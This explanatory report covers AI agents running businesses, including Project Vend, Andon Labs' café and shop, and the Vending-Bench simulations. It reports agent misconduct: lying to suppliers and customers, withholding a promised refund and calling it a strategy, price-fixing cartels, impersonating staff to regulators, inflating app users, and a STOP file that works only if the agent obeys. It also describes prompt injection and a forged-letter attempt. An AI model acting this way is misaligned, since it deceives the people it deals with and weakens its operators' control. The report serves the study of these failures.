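# AI agents that run shops, newsletters, radio stations and social media accounts

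## What it means for an AI agent to hold an operating role

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. Language models are the text-generating systems behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. A tool call is a structured request, such as an instruction to send an email or change a price, that ordinary software carries out. Since 2025, AI companies, start-ups and journalists have given agents continuing jobs, including managing vending machines, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, choosing what radio stations broadcast, writing newsletters and posting on social media. An agent holds an operating role when it has a continuing job like these and decides and acts without anyone asking it each time.

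When a café owner asks a chat assistant how many napkins to order, it suggests a number and she decides what to do with it. An agent that manages the café checks the stock, chooses a quantity and emails the wholesaler without being asked, and the owner may learn of the order only when the boxes arrive. In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Duet attributes this difference to delegated authority: agents take actions on an organisation's behalf, whereas earlier systems recommended them. Duet compares setting up such an agent to hiring. The organisation assesses what the candidate can do, grants access and decides how closely to supervise. But because the agent has no reputation to lose, the organisation has to impose the caution that an employee would bring to the job.

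Agents vary in how much they do on their own initiative. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post that the San Francisco shop's agent, Luna, wrote in its own name, describes dozens of decisions a day. In one week these included ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards, making consignment deals with artists and changing staff schedules, all without prior human approval. When a checkout tool broke, Luna referred the problem to "the Board", its term for its overseers. The post is Luna's own account, written in response to sceptics who had asked for logs, but it includes none. A clerk at the shop told *IEEE Spectrum* that he felt almost as though he ran the place himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist", a remark quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An operating role can also include an approval step, a point at which a human must agree before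 an action takes effect. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the vending machine in the company's own offices, explains that the agent never received a payment interface, so it had to check with a human before every purchase.

Such an agent's actions also have effects that deleting a conversation does not undo. According to AP's *The barista is human* (2026), Mona, the agent in charge of the Stockholm café, set up contracts for electricity and internet, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and advertised for staff.

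An agent in an operating role deals mostly with strangers, including wholesalers, job applicants, officials and customers, and some of them want to cheat it. Misleading a chat assistant mostly gets a person a worse answer, but a misled shop agent may give away stock. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters had an agent, Vendo, buy supplies for a conference. One editor used a different AI system to forge a letter on hotel letterhead, included senior colleagues' names, and told Vendo to treat the request as official, but Vendo refused. Other approaches are merely odd. Observer reports that one person wrote to Mona offering to pay in advance for 300 coffees to give away, and that another AI agent held a video meeting with Mona to learn about running a business.

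### One working cycle

A language model produces text only when a program sends it text, and by itself it keeps no record of the exchange. An agent can hold a continuing job because of its harness, the software around the model that passes it messages, runs its tool calls and stores its notes. The harness wakes the agent by sending the model a new input. *Context Is the Job*, a post from Field Notes Studio, a small company that claims to be run by agents, describes each run as starting from nothing, like a stranger taking over the same job.

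The simplest harness is a loop, and *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes one in full. The paper tests whether models can keep a simple job going for months of simulated time by having them run a simulated vending-machine business. One turn of such a loop, for a café instead of a vending machine, runs as follows.

1. A timer or an incoming message triggers the harness, which wakes the agent. In Vending-Bench this happens every simulated morning, with a notice of what customers bought the day before and whether new email has come in.
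2. The harness assembles the model's input from the system prompt (the standing instructions that give the agent its role and goal), the recent history of the job and the new message. Mona's instructions, as AP reports them, were short: try to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details alone, and ask for new tools if necessary.
3. The model calls tools to read its stored notes and its inbox. A barista has written that napkins are running low.
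4. The model chooses its next tool call, an email to the wholesaler ordering 2,000 napkins.
5. The harness sends the email and adds the outcome to the history. When the wholesaler's reply comes in, the model reads that the order will arrive in eight days. Steps 4 and 5 repeat for as long as there is work, and a single morning may take dozens of calls.
6. The model writes a note about the order and ends its turn. In Vending-Bench it does this with a tool that moves the simulation to the next day. The agent then stays inactive until the next trigger.

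Only a correctly formed tool call has any effect in this loop. In one Vending-Bench run, OpenAI's o3-mini began writing that it would advance to the next day but didn't make the tool call to do so. The harness replied each time with a stock instruction to continue by using its tools. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.

An agent can also create its own timers and messages. In the second phase of its vending project, Anthropic gave the agent a tool for setting itself reminders, so it could, for example, follow up on Friday about a promise a supplier made on Tuesday.

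### When the last order drops out of view

The history in step 2 cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many current models accept around 200,000 tokens, and some accept about a million. An academic paper is roughly 10,000 tokens long. A harness may pass on much less than the model could accept, because every token costs money and long inputs can make a model's work worse. Backlund and Petersson gave their agents the last 30,000 tokens of history in most of their experiments.

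Suppose that figure applies to the café, and that emails, tool results and the model's own text add 5,000 tokens a day. On Monday morning the agent orders its 2,000 napkins, due the following Tuesday. By Sunday morning another 30,000 tokens have accumulated and the order has dropped out of the input. The stock count now shows 60 napkins, the barista has complained again, and nothing in the input shows that a delivery is on its way. Ordering 2,000 napkins is therefore sensible given what the model can see, and the café ends up with 4,000 napkins and two invoices. No single step looks like a malfunction, and if the delivery slips by another week, the agent could place a third order.

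Something similar may have happened at a tiny café in Stockholm, where Mona's purchases included 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits, according to AP. Hanna Petersson, a member of the technical staff at Andon Labs, the company behind the café, attributed the ordering problems to the limited context window. Once an old order is outside it, she said, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

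The usual remedy is to store notes. A Microsoft (2026) post about a memory tool for programming agents compares the context window to a computer's working memory, which is fast but empties on restart, and a stored record to its disk. The Vending-Bench agents had three such stores, none with a fixed size limit: a scratchpad for free text, a table of labelled entries, and a database that finds passages with similar meanings. A line in any of them reading "2,000 napkins ordered, due Tuesday" would have prevented the second order if the agent had looked it up on Sunday before writing to the wholesaler.

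Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer in the original Vending-Bench tests, wrote a long summary into its scratchpad every day but never retrieved one. Notes can also be false. Vendo, swamped by dozens of simultaneous requests from the *Fortune* staff, recorded items as bought when it had not bought them, then ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference. A false note is worse than a missing one because the agent reads it as fact the next day. Some harnesses have the model summarise the history when it gets too long, instead of cutting off the oldest part, but this can also lose information. Microsoft describes half an hour of debugging being reduced to two paragraphs that left out the details needed for the next step.

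A more reliable solution is to keep the record outside the model. If the stock system lists open orders, the Sunday check returns "60 in stock, 2,000 on the way" whether or not the agent kept notes. Anthropic moved in this direction when it gave its vending agent a customer database like those sales departments use, and an inventory that always showed each item's purchase price.

Lost records do not explain every bad order. Mona also bought canned tomatoes, which no dish on the menu used. Backlund and Petersson compared the day an agent's history first filled the context window with the day its sales stopped, and found no clear relation between the two. They also varied the amount of history given to one small model, GPT-4o mini, and the agents that received more did worse. They tested models from early 2025 with five runs per setting, so the result provides little evidence about how today's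 models handle long inputs, but it does count against the idea that a larger window would solve the problem. In the most common failure in the simulation, the agent treated goods as delivered on the morning of the due date, when they would arrive later that day, and went wrong when it could not find them.

### Several agents with separate jobs

Many of these businesses divide the work among several agents, each with its own instructions, tools and history. In Vending-Bench, the main agent handles email, research and money, while a sub-agent stocks the machine, collects cash and sets prices. The sub-agent stands in for the human or robot a real machine would need. According to Lichtenberg, Andon Labs' shop and café have a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. Anthropic's vending business grew to three agents: Claudius, the original shopkeeper; Clothius,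 which designed and ordered custom merchandise; and Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive and set targets for Claudius.

Dividing the work among agents keeps each agent's history shorter and more focused on one subject, but facts can get lost when one agent hands work to another. The main agent in Vending-Bench learns what happened at the machine only from its sub-agent's report. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to question the sub-agent after giving it a task, while the other models generally did not follow up. An extra agent also does not provide a second opinion if it runs on the same model. Anthropic thought that Clothius helped, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's, but found that Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

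### From a vending machine to radio stations

The real-world projects followed one another within about a year.

- June 2025: Anthropic discloses that an agent built on its model Claude has been running a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom.
- December 2025: Anthropic reports on a second phase, with further machines in San Francisco, New York and London.
- 9 April 2026: Andon Labs announces Andon Market, the San Francisco shop under Luna, in a post that PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* summarises.
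- 18 April 2026: Mona's café goes live in Stockholm, by the date in Business Today's *Meet Mona the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026).
- 13 May 2026: Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) presents four stations, each under a different model, which had by then been on air for six months according to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*.
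- September 2026: Andon Labs offers outsiders a waiting list for Pion, the platform on which it runs its own businesses.
- November 2026: the café is still running and still without a profit, as Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports.

### Who runs these projects, and why

Andon Labs, a small company, is behind most of that list. Lukas Petersson and Emil Fröberg founded it in 2023 under the name Vectorview, according to *Andon Labs*, a profile on the site of AI Engineer, a conference for AI developers. Axel Backlund joined later as a co-founder, and Fröberg has since stepped down as chief executive. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backed the company, lists a team of ten in its directory entry, *Andon Labs*. The company sells evaluations, which test how well a model performs tasks on its own, mainly to the AI laboratories whose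 models it tests. Those it has worked with include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to AP. Its benchmarks include a successor to Vending-Bench that simulates a full year of business, a test in which models turn photographs of apartments into floor plans, and one in which they direct a delivery robot around a household.

For this business, the shop and the café are tests outside the simulator. Backlund told Observer that AI suffers from "a lack of measuring", and the founders have written that they expect AI-run companies to come regardless and would rather run the first ones themselves and monitor them closely. They also want to build such companies. According to the directory entry, the safety that comes from human oversight is "a mirage" and the company's goal is a "Safe Autonomous Organization". Petersson has talked on a podcast about automating every part of an organisation.

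So the company that designs most of these trials also reports on them, sells tests to the makers of the models, and now offers a platform for running agents in the same way. These roles give the company reasons to publicise both striking failures and striking competence, though they don't make its figures false. Backlund told Observer that coverage of the failures alone misses how capable the agents are. The shop is also a loose test of retail skill. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the store lead, Felix Johnson, said the staff were not pushing sales and mainly wanted to see what went right and wrong.

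The laboratories have a narrower interest. Anthropic wanted to know how its model would behave in situations that nobody had thought to simulate, and its employees created many of them by trying to talk the shopkeeping agent into discounts. When the employees lost interest, Anthropic handed the agent to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to test it in a hostile setting outside the company's control. Journalists have since become regular testers. They are useful because they have no stake in the agent's success, but they look for a good story and their trials are short. Start-ups that put agents in charge of websites, newsletters or online products mostly hope for revenue, and their public accounts of how well the agents perform also serve as advertising.

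## What the agents are allowed to do with money, accounts and people

An agent can act only through the tools and accounts its operator connects to the harness. A permission is any account, credential, budget or authority that lets the agent act on the world. Two agents built on similar models can do very different amounts of damage if their permissions differ. Claudius, in Anthropic's office, could not pay for anything, while Luna, at the San Francisco shop, has a bank account, a phone line and two employees to direct.

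### Seven kinds of permission

Reading is the least risky permission. The agent looks at an inbox, sales figures, web pages or camera images, and misreading a sales report does no harm until the agent acts on it. But once an agent has seen private information, nobody can undo that, and a stranger may have written the text it reads in order to manipulate it. Reading can also lead directly to decisions about people. Luna sees the shop through security cameras, and PYMNTS reports that after it noticed a worker using a phone during a slow hour, it added stricter phone rules to the staff handbook. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs called the moment "dystopian".

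Agents can contact outsiders by email, phone and chat. An agent can correct a wrong message, but the recipient may already have acted on it. Anthropic disclosed that Claudius, for a time, told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Mona, the Stockholm café's agent, posed as two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Such messages hurt the company's credibility, and an apology only partly repairs the damage.

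An agent can delete what it posts on a website or social media account, but not the copies other people made, and it can't take back what radio listeners have already heard. Prices are easier to correct, but a customer who has already bought at the wrong price will expect to keep the bargain. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a trial in which an agent called Saul had 24 hours to grow an iPhone app. In the last 12 hours Saul changed the app's price six times, and just before the deadline it made the app free.

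An agent cannot spend more than its account or card allows, and returns and refunds may recover part of a loss, though they help less with food. According to the Andon Labs post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes in its first week of stocking the café. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf in view of customers and named it the "Hall of Shame".

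An agent that can sign up for services can take on recurring costs. Cancelling a contract, such as Mona's for the café's electricity, stops future bills, sometimes only after a notice period, but doesn't refund past payments. Many websites also try to block automated visitors. Luna's post for Andon Market lists creating accounts on discussion sites such as Hacker News, even with permission, among the things Luna cannot do.

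Directing staff includes hiring, scheduling, giving instructions and possibly dismissal. Dismissal can be harder to reverse than a scheduling mistake, because the employee may not be able to get the job back. The agent Luna wrote that it could "technically" fire its two employees but would try to work with them first. This is Luna's own description of its authority, and it had not fired either of them.

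Administering a computer is the broadest permission because it can include most of the others. An agent with administrator rights can install programs, change files and use any account that is logged in on the machine. Saul had these rights on a Mac mini, and 908 of its 1,129 tool calls were typed commands to the operating system. Chrome once used up all the memory available to applications, and the agent lost three hours without noticing the cause. A restart fixed that problem, but deleted files can be recovered only from a backup, and the owner has to replace any password that leaks.

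Operators tend to be most careful about money, but spending is the permission whose worst outcome is easiest to calculate in advance. An email account costs almost nothing to provide, and the harm an agent can do with one has no comparable limit. After Saul sent a stream of messages to people who had signed up to test the app, Bottleneck Labs wrote that giving the agent an email address "might have been a mistake".

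### Six sets of permissions compared

The table compares six deployments. The last row covers Tally, the agent behind Running Unattended's website *A business with nobody at the desk*, where it tries to turn $100 into $10,000 of revenue in 60 days. Almost all the entries come from the operators or the agents themselves.

| Agent | Budget | Spending approval | Channels | Authority over people | What humans kept |
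|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius, Anthropic's vending agent | Not stated | A human, before every purchase | Slack, web search, later a browser | None; could ask for help with restocking | Payments, deliveries, filling the shelves |
| Luna, San Francisco shop | $100,000 | None for routine orders, by its own account | Email, Slack, phone, website, social media; cameras for watching the shop | Hires, schedules and sets staff rules | Lease, legal employment, physical work |
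| Mona, Stockholm café | Under $5,000 left a few weeks after opening | None reported | Email, Slack, a telephone in the café | Hired the baristas and instructs them | Lease, making and serving coffee |
| Four radio agents | $20 | None reported | Broadcasts, email, an X account | None reported | Setting up the stations |
| Saul, Bottleneck Labs | $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual card | None reported | Email, web browser, the app itself | None | The bank login, the decision when to stop |
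| Tally, Running Unattended | $100 on a prepaid card | None reported within the card's limit | Website, email newsletter, Bluesky, X | None | Opening the accounts, owning the business |

Luna has a budget of $100,000, compared with $20 for the radio agents, and correspondingly wider access. blooloop reports that Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. Observer and blooloop report that it pays with a corporate credit card, while *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, which draws on *New York Times* reporting, describes a debit card and a bank account holding $100,000. A debit card would normally limit Luna's spending to the account balance, but a credit card could create a debt.

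*Meet Mona* (2026), Daily Sabah's copy of an AP report, gives Mona's remaining budget. By the time of the report, the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales. Much of the money spent had gone on one-off setup costs, according to *An AI Agent Runs This Experimental Swedish Café*, another copy of the same report, so the low balance alone is weak evidence of how well Mona bought supplies.

### What a person or company still has to supply

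The largest commitment behind the San Francisco shop is its lease, which the founders signed and which is outside the agent's budget. Observer gives the rent as $7,500 a month for three years, or $270,000 in total. Luna told a reporter that it had signed the lease itself, but PYMNTS notes that the law required a human notary. Andon Labs also signed the lease for the café.

Bank and payment accounts require an identifiable person. RepeatMD, whose app serves medical practices, tells American customers that to open an account with Stripe, an online payment processor, they must enter a representative's legal name, date of birth, home address and the last four digits of a Social Security number, among other details. RepeatMD says these questions come from federal "Know Your Customer" rules, which require financial companies to identify the people they serve. Tally's owner opened the accounts for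 the same reason, and the site calls this work "bank-side things an AI legally can't do".

Luna chose its two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so the company would still owe them their wages if the shop ran out of money. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's assurance that "No one’s livelihood depends on an AI’s judgment alone", followed by the words "For now."

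Permits and licences also need a legal identity, meaning a person or registered company that an authority can hold to the conditions. Mona could fill in the forms and send the emails, but it had no legal identity. Whoever supplies the identity keeps some practical control. The account holder can ask the bank to block the card, and the employer can overrule a dismissal.

### How operators enforce limits

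Operators restrict agents mainly by writing rules into the system prompt, leaving out tools, capping the money on a card or account, or adding an approval step.

A written rule is the weakest of these because only the model applies it. The rule is text in the model's input, like emails from suppliers and messages from customers. If the model misapplies the rule, or a customer persuades it that an exception applies, the harness still carries out the tool call. Claudius had no authority to employ anyone, yet when an Anthropic employee reported thefts from the fridge, it offered that person a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Anthropic reports that Claudius backed down only after another employee objected.

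Even an emergency stop may be only a written rule. Tally's setup includes a file named STOP, which is supposed to halt the agent. Tally examined the file and reported that in the cloud it works only because the agent chooses to obey it. The limits Tally could not reason its way around were the $100 card and what Running Unattended calls its "narrow keys", which are credentials that let software use a service only for certain operations.

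Written rules are still useful. Anthropic found that better prompts reduced Claudius's unwise discounts and stopped its long night-time conversations with its chief executive, Seymour Cash. Many instructions, such as to be friendly or to compare suppliers before quoting a price, require judgement that a card's spending limit can't replace.

Leaving out a tool is a stronger limit because the software running the agent then has no action to carry out. In the first phase of Anthropic's project, the email tool could not send real emails. Claudius believed it was writing to wholesalers, but its messages went to Andon Labs. A missing tool blocks only the actions that need it, so Claudius could still make promises even though it had no way to pay. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to agree a fixed price for 400 pounds of onions months ahead. A 1958 US law bans such contracts, and a staff member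 stepped in.

An agent may also try other ways to pay when one fails. Saul wanted to pay a testing service $99.50 for 50 people to try its app. It first created a virtual card through its bank, but a fault kept it from retrieving the security code. Its session with a second card provider had expired, and it logged back in with the wrong email address, which opened an empty wallet. It then tried a bank transfer through Stripe, but it had only keys to the bank's software and no login. Finally, it emailed the testing service to ask for transfer instructions. Its balance fell by $99.50 over the trial, so the payment evidently went through. Bottleneck Labs had intended Saul to be able to spend money, so these obstacles were accidents, not safeguards. But if an operator relied on a missing tool to restrict a capable agent, the agent would probably try alternatives in much the same way.

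A card's spending limit applies regardless of the model's reasoning, but it restricts only the amount spent. Saul stayed within its budget when it made a purchase to inflate the app's user numbers. Some virtual cards also restrict payments to one merchant. Saul's first card did, but Saul set that restriction itself, so it gave the owner little protection.

An approval step lets someone consider the purpose of a purchase as well as its price. Having a human check every purchase, as Anthropic did with Claudius, takes that person's time and slows the business. Another agent can do the checking instead. Seymour Cash, an agent that had to approve Claudius's financial decisions, refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers. But Anthropic found that it granted such requests about eight times as often as it refused them, which implies more than 800 approvals. Discounts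 fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so customers still received much of the same generosity in other forms.

### How payment schemes record a person's authorisation

A card number works for anyone who has it, and a merchant who receives one from an agent can't tell what the cardholder agreed to. Since 2025, payment and technology companies have been designing ways for an agent to prove what the cardholder authorized. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025 with support from more than 60 companies, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

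In April 2026 Google updated its payments protocol, AP2, to support purchases made while the user is away, and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, a non-profit industry group (Nawrocki, 2026). The alliance is using AP2 as a starting point for common standards, together with Verifiable Intent, a compatible framework that Mastercard developed with Google (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group writing the payment standards (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

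Stripe's digital wallet, Link, offers a simpler arrangement. In a guide from Browserbase, an agent prepares an order for a bouquet on a florist's website, within a $100 budget. Link then prompts the user to approve the order and supplies the payment card. This works well for a single bouquet, but a shop agent like Luna buys far more often, and its owner could spend much of the day approving orders.

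AP2 can record in advance what a user allows, in a digitally signed statement called a mandate. The signature depends on a secret key, and anyone checking it can detect later changes to the text. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, while a closed mandate authorises one particular basket and payment. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for the purchase of a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers.

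1. The user tells a shopping agent what to buy. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows one pair of these sneakers, in women's size 9, from one named merchant. The payment mandate allows that merchant to receive up to $200. Both expire after an hour.
2. A confirmation screen shows the user these terms. It must run on ordinary software, with no language model involved. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates with the user's key. The mandates also name the agent's own key, so a thief who copied them could not use them. The user can now leave.
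3. The agent fills a basket on the merchant's site. The merchant returns a signed offer of one pair for $199.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates, one for this basket and one for a $199 payment by card. Both contain a hash, a short code calculated from the merchant's offer, which ties them to that offer alone.
5. The company that holds the user's card details checks the signatures, the merchant and the amount. Because $199 is below the $200 limit, it issues a payment token, a temporary substitute for the card number.
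6. The merchant checks that the basket matches the checkout mandate and requests payment. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this basket.
7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

At $205 the payment would fail at step 5, whatever the agent's reasons for buying. The documentation assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as a product description. It therefore treats every model as a potential attacker and requires conventional code to do the checking. A manipulated agent could still choose a bad product where the mandate leaves it a choice, but the user's loss stays within the signed limits. Protection against paying twice is less complete. The agent must not use the same mandate for a second basket unless the first attempt has failed, but the rules allow payment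 companies to reject overlapping requests without requiring them to.

If the user disputes the charge, the mandates and receipts show what the user approved and what each party received. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves the procedure for settling the dispute to others.

The protocol is better suited to a single purchase than to running a business. A payment mandate can repeat, for instance monthly with a total budget of $1,000, but under the current rules a list of permitted items can't cover more than one order. A café's agent also has to decide what to buy as stock runs down, so its owner can't list every item in advance. The owner could instead approve certain wholesalers and a monthly budget. Those terms would stop a payment to an unknown supplier, but they would have let Mona buy the canned tomatoes.

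## Running a simulated vending business

Vending-Bench, the simulation behind the working cycle described earlier, tests whether an agent can earn money by having many models run the same small business several times each. Backlund and Petersson chose a vending machine because each task involved is easy on its own. If an agent fails, it is probably because it could not keep doing easy tasks correctly for months.

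### The rules, and a first week

In the original version, from February 2025, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. The machine has twelve slots, half for small items and half for large ones. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times.

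The suppliers and customers are simulated. The agent searches the web for wholesalers and emails them, and overnight another model, GPT-4o, writes their replies using facts about the real companies. To place an order, the agent must state the items, quantities, delivery address and account to charge.

GPT-4o also sets three numbers for each product: a reference price, the number of units sold on an ordinary day at that price, and an elasticity, which measures how sharply sales fall as the price rises. A formula calculates sales from these numbers, adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products in the machine, then adds random noise. Here is an invented example of a first week with one product, cola.

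1. On Monday the agent emails a wholesaler. The fee leaves it with $498.
2. On Tuesday the wholesaler offers cola at $1 a can, and the agent orders 100 for Friday. After the payment and the fee, it has $396.
3. On Wednesday and Thursday it has nothing to sell, and its balance falls to $392.
4. On Friday morning the storeroom is still empty. The cans arrive later that day, and the sub-agent loads some into the machine at $2 each. The balance is $390.
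5. On Saturday the formula starts from ordinary sales of 6 cans at the reference price of $2, then adds 20% for the weekend and 10% for sunshine. The result is 7.9, so the machine sells 8 cans. The agent has $388 in its account and $16 in the machine.

If the agent had charged $2.50, 25% above the reference price, an elasticity of −1.5 would have cut sales by 37.5%, to 5 cans. Its profit over the wholesale price would have been $7.50 instead of $8.

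The agent's score is its net worth, which is the sum of its cash, the money in the machine and the unsold stock at wholesale prices. On Saturday night that comes to $388 + $16 + $92, or $496.

### Results from early 2025

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $907 for OpenAI's o3-mini. But results varied widely between runs of the same model. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs, and its worst run ended at $476 without a sale. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572 because of one good run, while the other four failed within days. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more cash than the original $500. Much of the net worth in Sonnet's most valuable run was unsold stock, because the agent kept ordering new goods instead of using what it had in storage.

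For comparison, one person did the same job for five hours through a chat interface and reached $844 after 67 simulated days. Only Sonnet and o3-mini did better on average, and both usually kept selling for longer than 67 days, so they had more time to earn. The participant thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they tried, which is plausible, but a single session can't confirm it.

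Many of the failed runs began with the mistake about delivery times described earlier, on a morning like the Friday in the example. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent also misread the rules and thought that ten days without sales would end the business. It looked for a support team that did not exist, announced that it was closing the business, and then noticed that it was still being charged the $2 fee. It reported this to the FBI as cybercrime. When the harness prompted it to continue, it still had $476, but it refused because it considered the business dead.

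Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and concluded that a supplier had cheated it. It threatened legal action every day, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 for goods worth $272.50. Agents could recover from such mistakes but rarely did. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure and spent hundreds of messages complaining, then began narrating its situation as a story. While narrating, it reread an old email, noticed the delivery date and went back to selling.

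The finding that these collapses had no clear link to a full context window rests on averages for nine models, too few to rule out a weaker link. The correlation between the day a model stopped selling and the day its context window filled was only 0.167, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context window was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before that point.

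### Dishonest suppliers and rival machines

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* replaced the original in 2025 and added difficulties from the company's experience with real machines. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing a deal. Deliveries arrive late, reliable wholesalers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 handled these problems badly. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs' finding that the model trusted suppliers too much. GPT-5.1 bought soda at $2.40 a can and once paid a wholesaler before getting an order specification, then found that the firm had closed.

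Each run now lasts a simulated year, and agents have better tools for notes and reminders. The final score counts only the bank balance, so the agent in the example would score $388 instead of $496 and would have to empty the machine for its sales to count. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with both founders, Backlund said that models now survive the whole year every time. They differ mostly in how well they buy. According to Andon Labs, the best performers use their tools at a steady rate all year and find low prices by haggling or changing suppliers.

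A third version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents at one location, each with its own machine. They can email one another, trade and undercut one another's prices, but each has its own score. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so an agent loses sales as soon as a rival undercuts it.

### Scores in September 2026

The latest results come from Andon Labs' leaderboard and its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 24 September. The table combines them with Andon Labs' reports of how each model behaved. Each average covers five or six runs.

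| Model | Average final balance | Fixed prices with rivals | Lied to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None mentioned | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No | No |
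| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Yes, but less than earlier Claude models | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Yes | Yes |

The best score has risen by about $822 a month, but newer models do not always earn more; Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. Small gaps in the ranking also mean little. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, which is less than the margins the leaderboard gives for their averages ($2,094 and $1,181). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also lists Vending-Bench 2 results, but it copies them from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so they are not an independent check.

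GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 also played four Arena games against one another. Sol won three and averaged $10,530, while Opus averaged $8,094 and Grok $7,930. All three earned less than they had alone.

The weak result for Opus 4.8 raises the question about memory again. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that the model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It did much better on a setting that made it reason less before acting. On the maximum setting, it produced about five times as much reasoning text, which filled the context window sooner, and the harness had to condense the history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the agent forgot more as a result. Petersson gave another explanation in his talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026, where he said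 that Anthropic had described removing a part of the model's training meant to develop business skills. The two explanations could both be true, but no controlled test supports either.

### Withheld refunds, invented quotes and cartels

Andon Labs published its account of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The model had set a record, but according to Inc., the company judged that it had taken worrying actions more often than its predecessors. In the best-known case, a simulated customer called Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar, and the agent promised a $3.50 refund that it never sent.

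Claude World's summary, *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), shortens the agent's reasoning in a way that makes it look like a cold calculation that answering more emails would cost more than $3.50. The reasoning is more confused in the longer extract that Petersson showed in his talk. There, the agent treats the cost of more emails as a reason to pay and writes, "Let me just send the refund and be done with it." It then changes its mind again and turns to finding cheaper suppliers. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the agent lied to a customer about having processed a refund. In Petersson's extract, the agent considers telling Bonnie that it has processed hers but rejects the idea as dishonest. But in its review of the year, the agent listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars.

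Opus 4.6 also told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, though it was buying elsewhere too, and got a 40% price cut. In the Arena it persuaded three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. When one rival ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at mark-ups of 22% to 75%. The mark-ups are hard bargaining, but real companies that agreed prices this way would be breaking competition law. These figures come from Claude World's summary. Andon Labs' May post confirms the general pattern for Opus 4.6 and two later models, which formed cartels, lied about refunds and used control over supplies to dictate a rival's prices.

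Claude World describes the agent's instructions as a single sentence that begins "Do whatever it takes", but the prompt that Andon Labs publishes is longer. It gives the agent a name, an employer and an address, and tells it that only its bank balance after a year will count. Petersson said the test creates incentives for misconduct but doesn't instruct the agent to misbehave. Every model runs in the same simple harness, so the results show how models differ under one goal, but not how much better each would behave if the prompt also told it to be honest.

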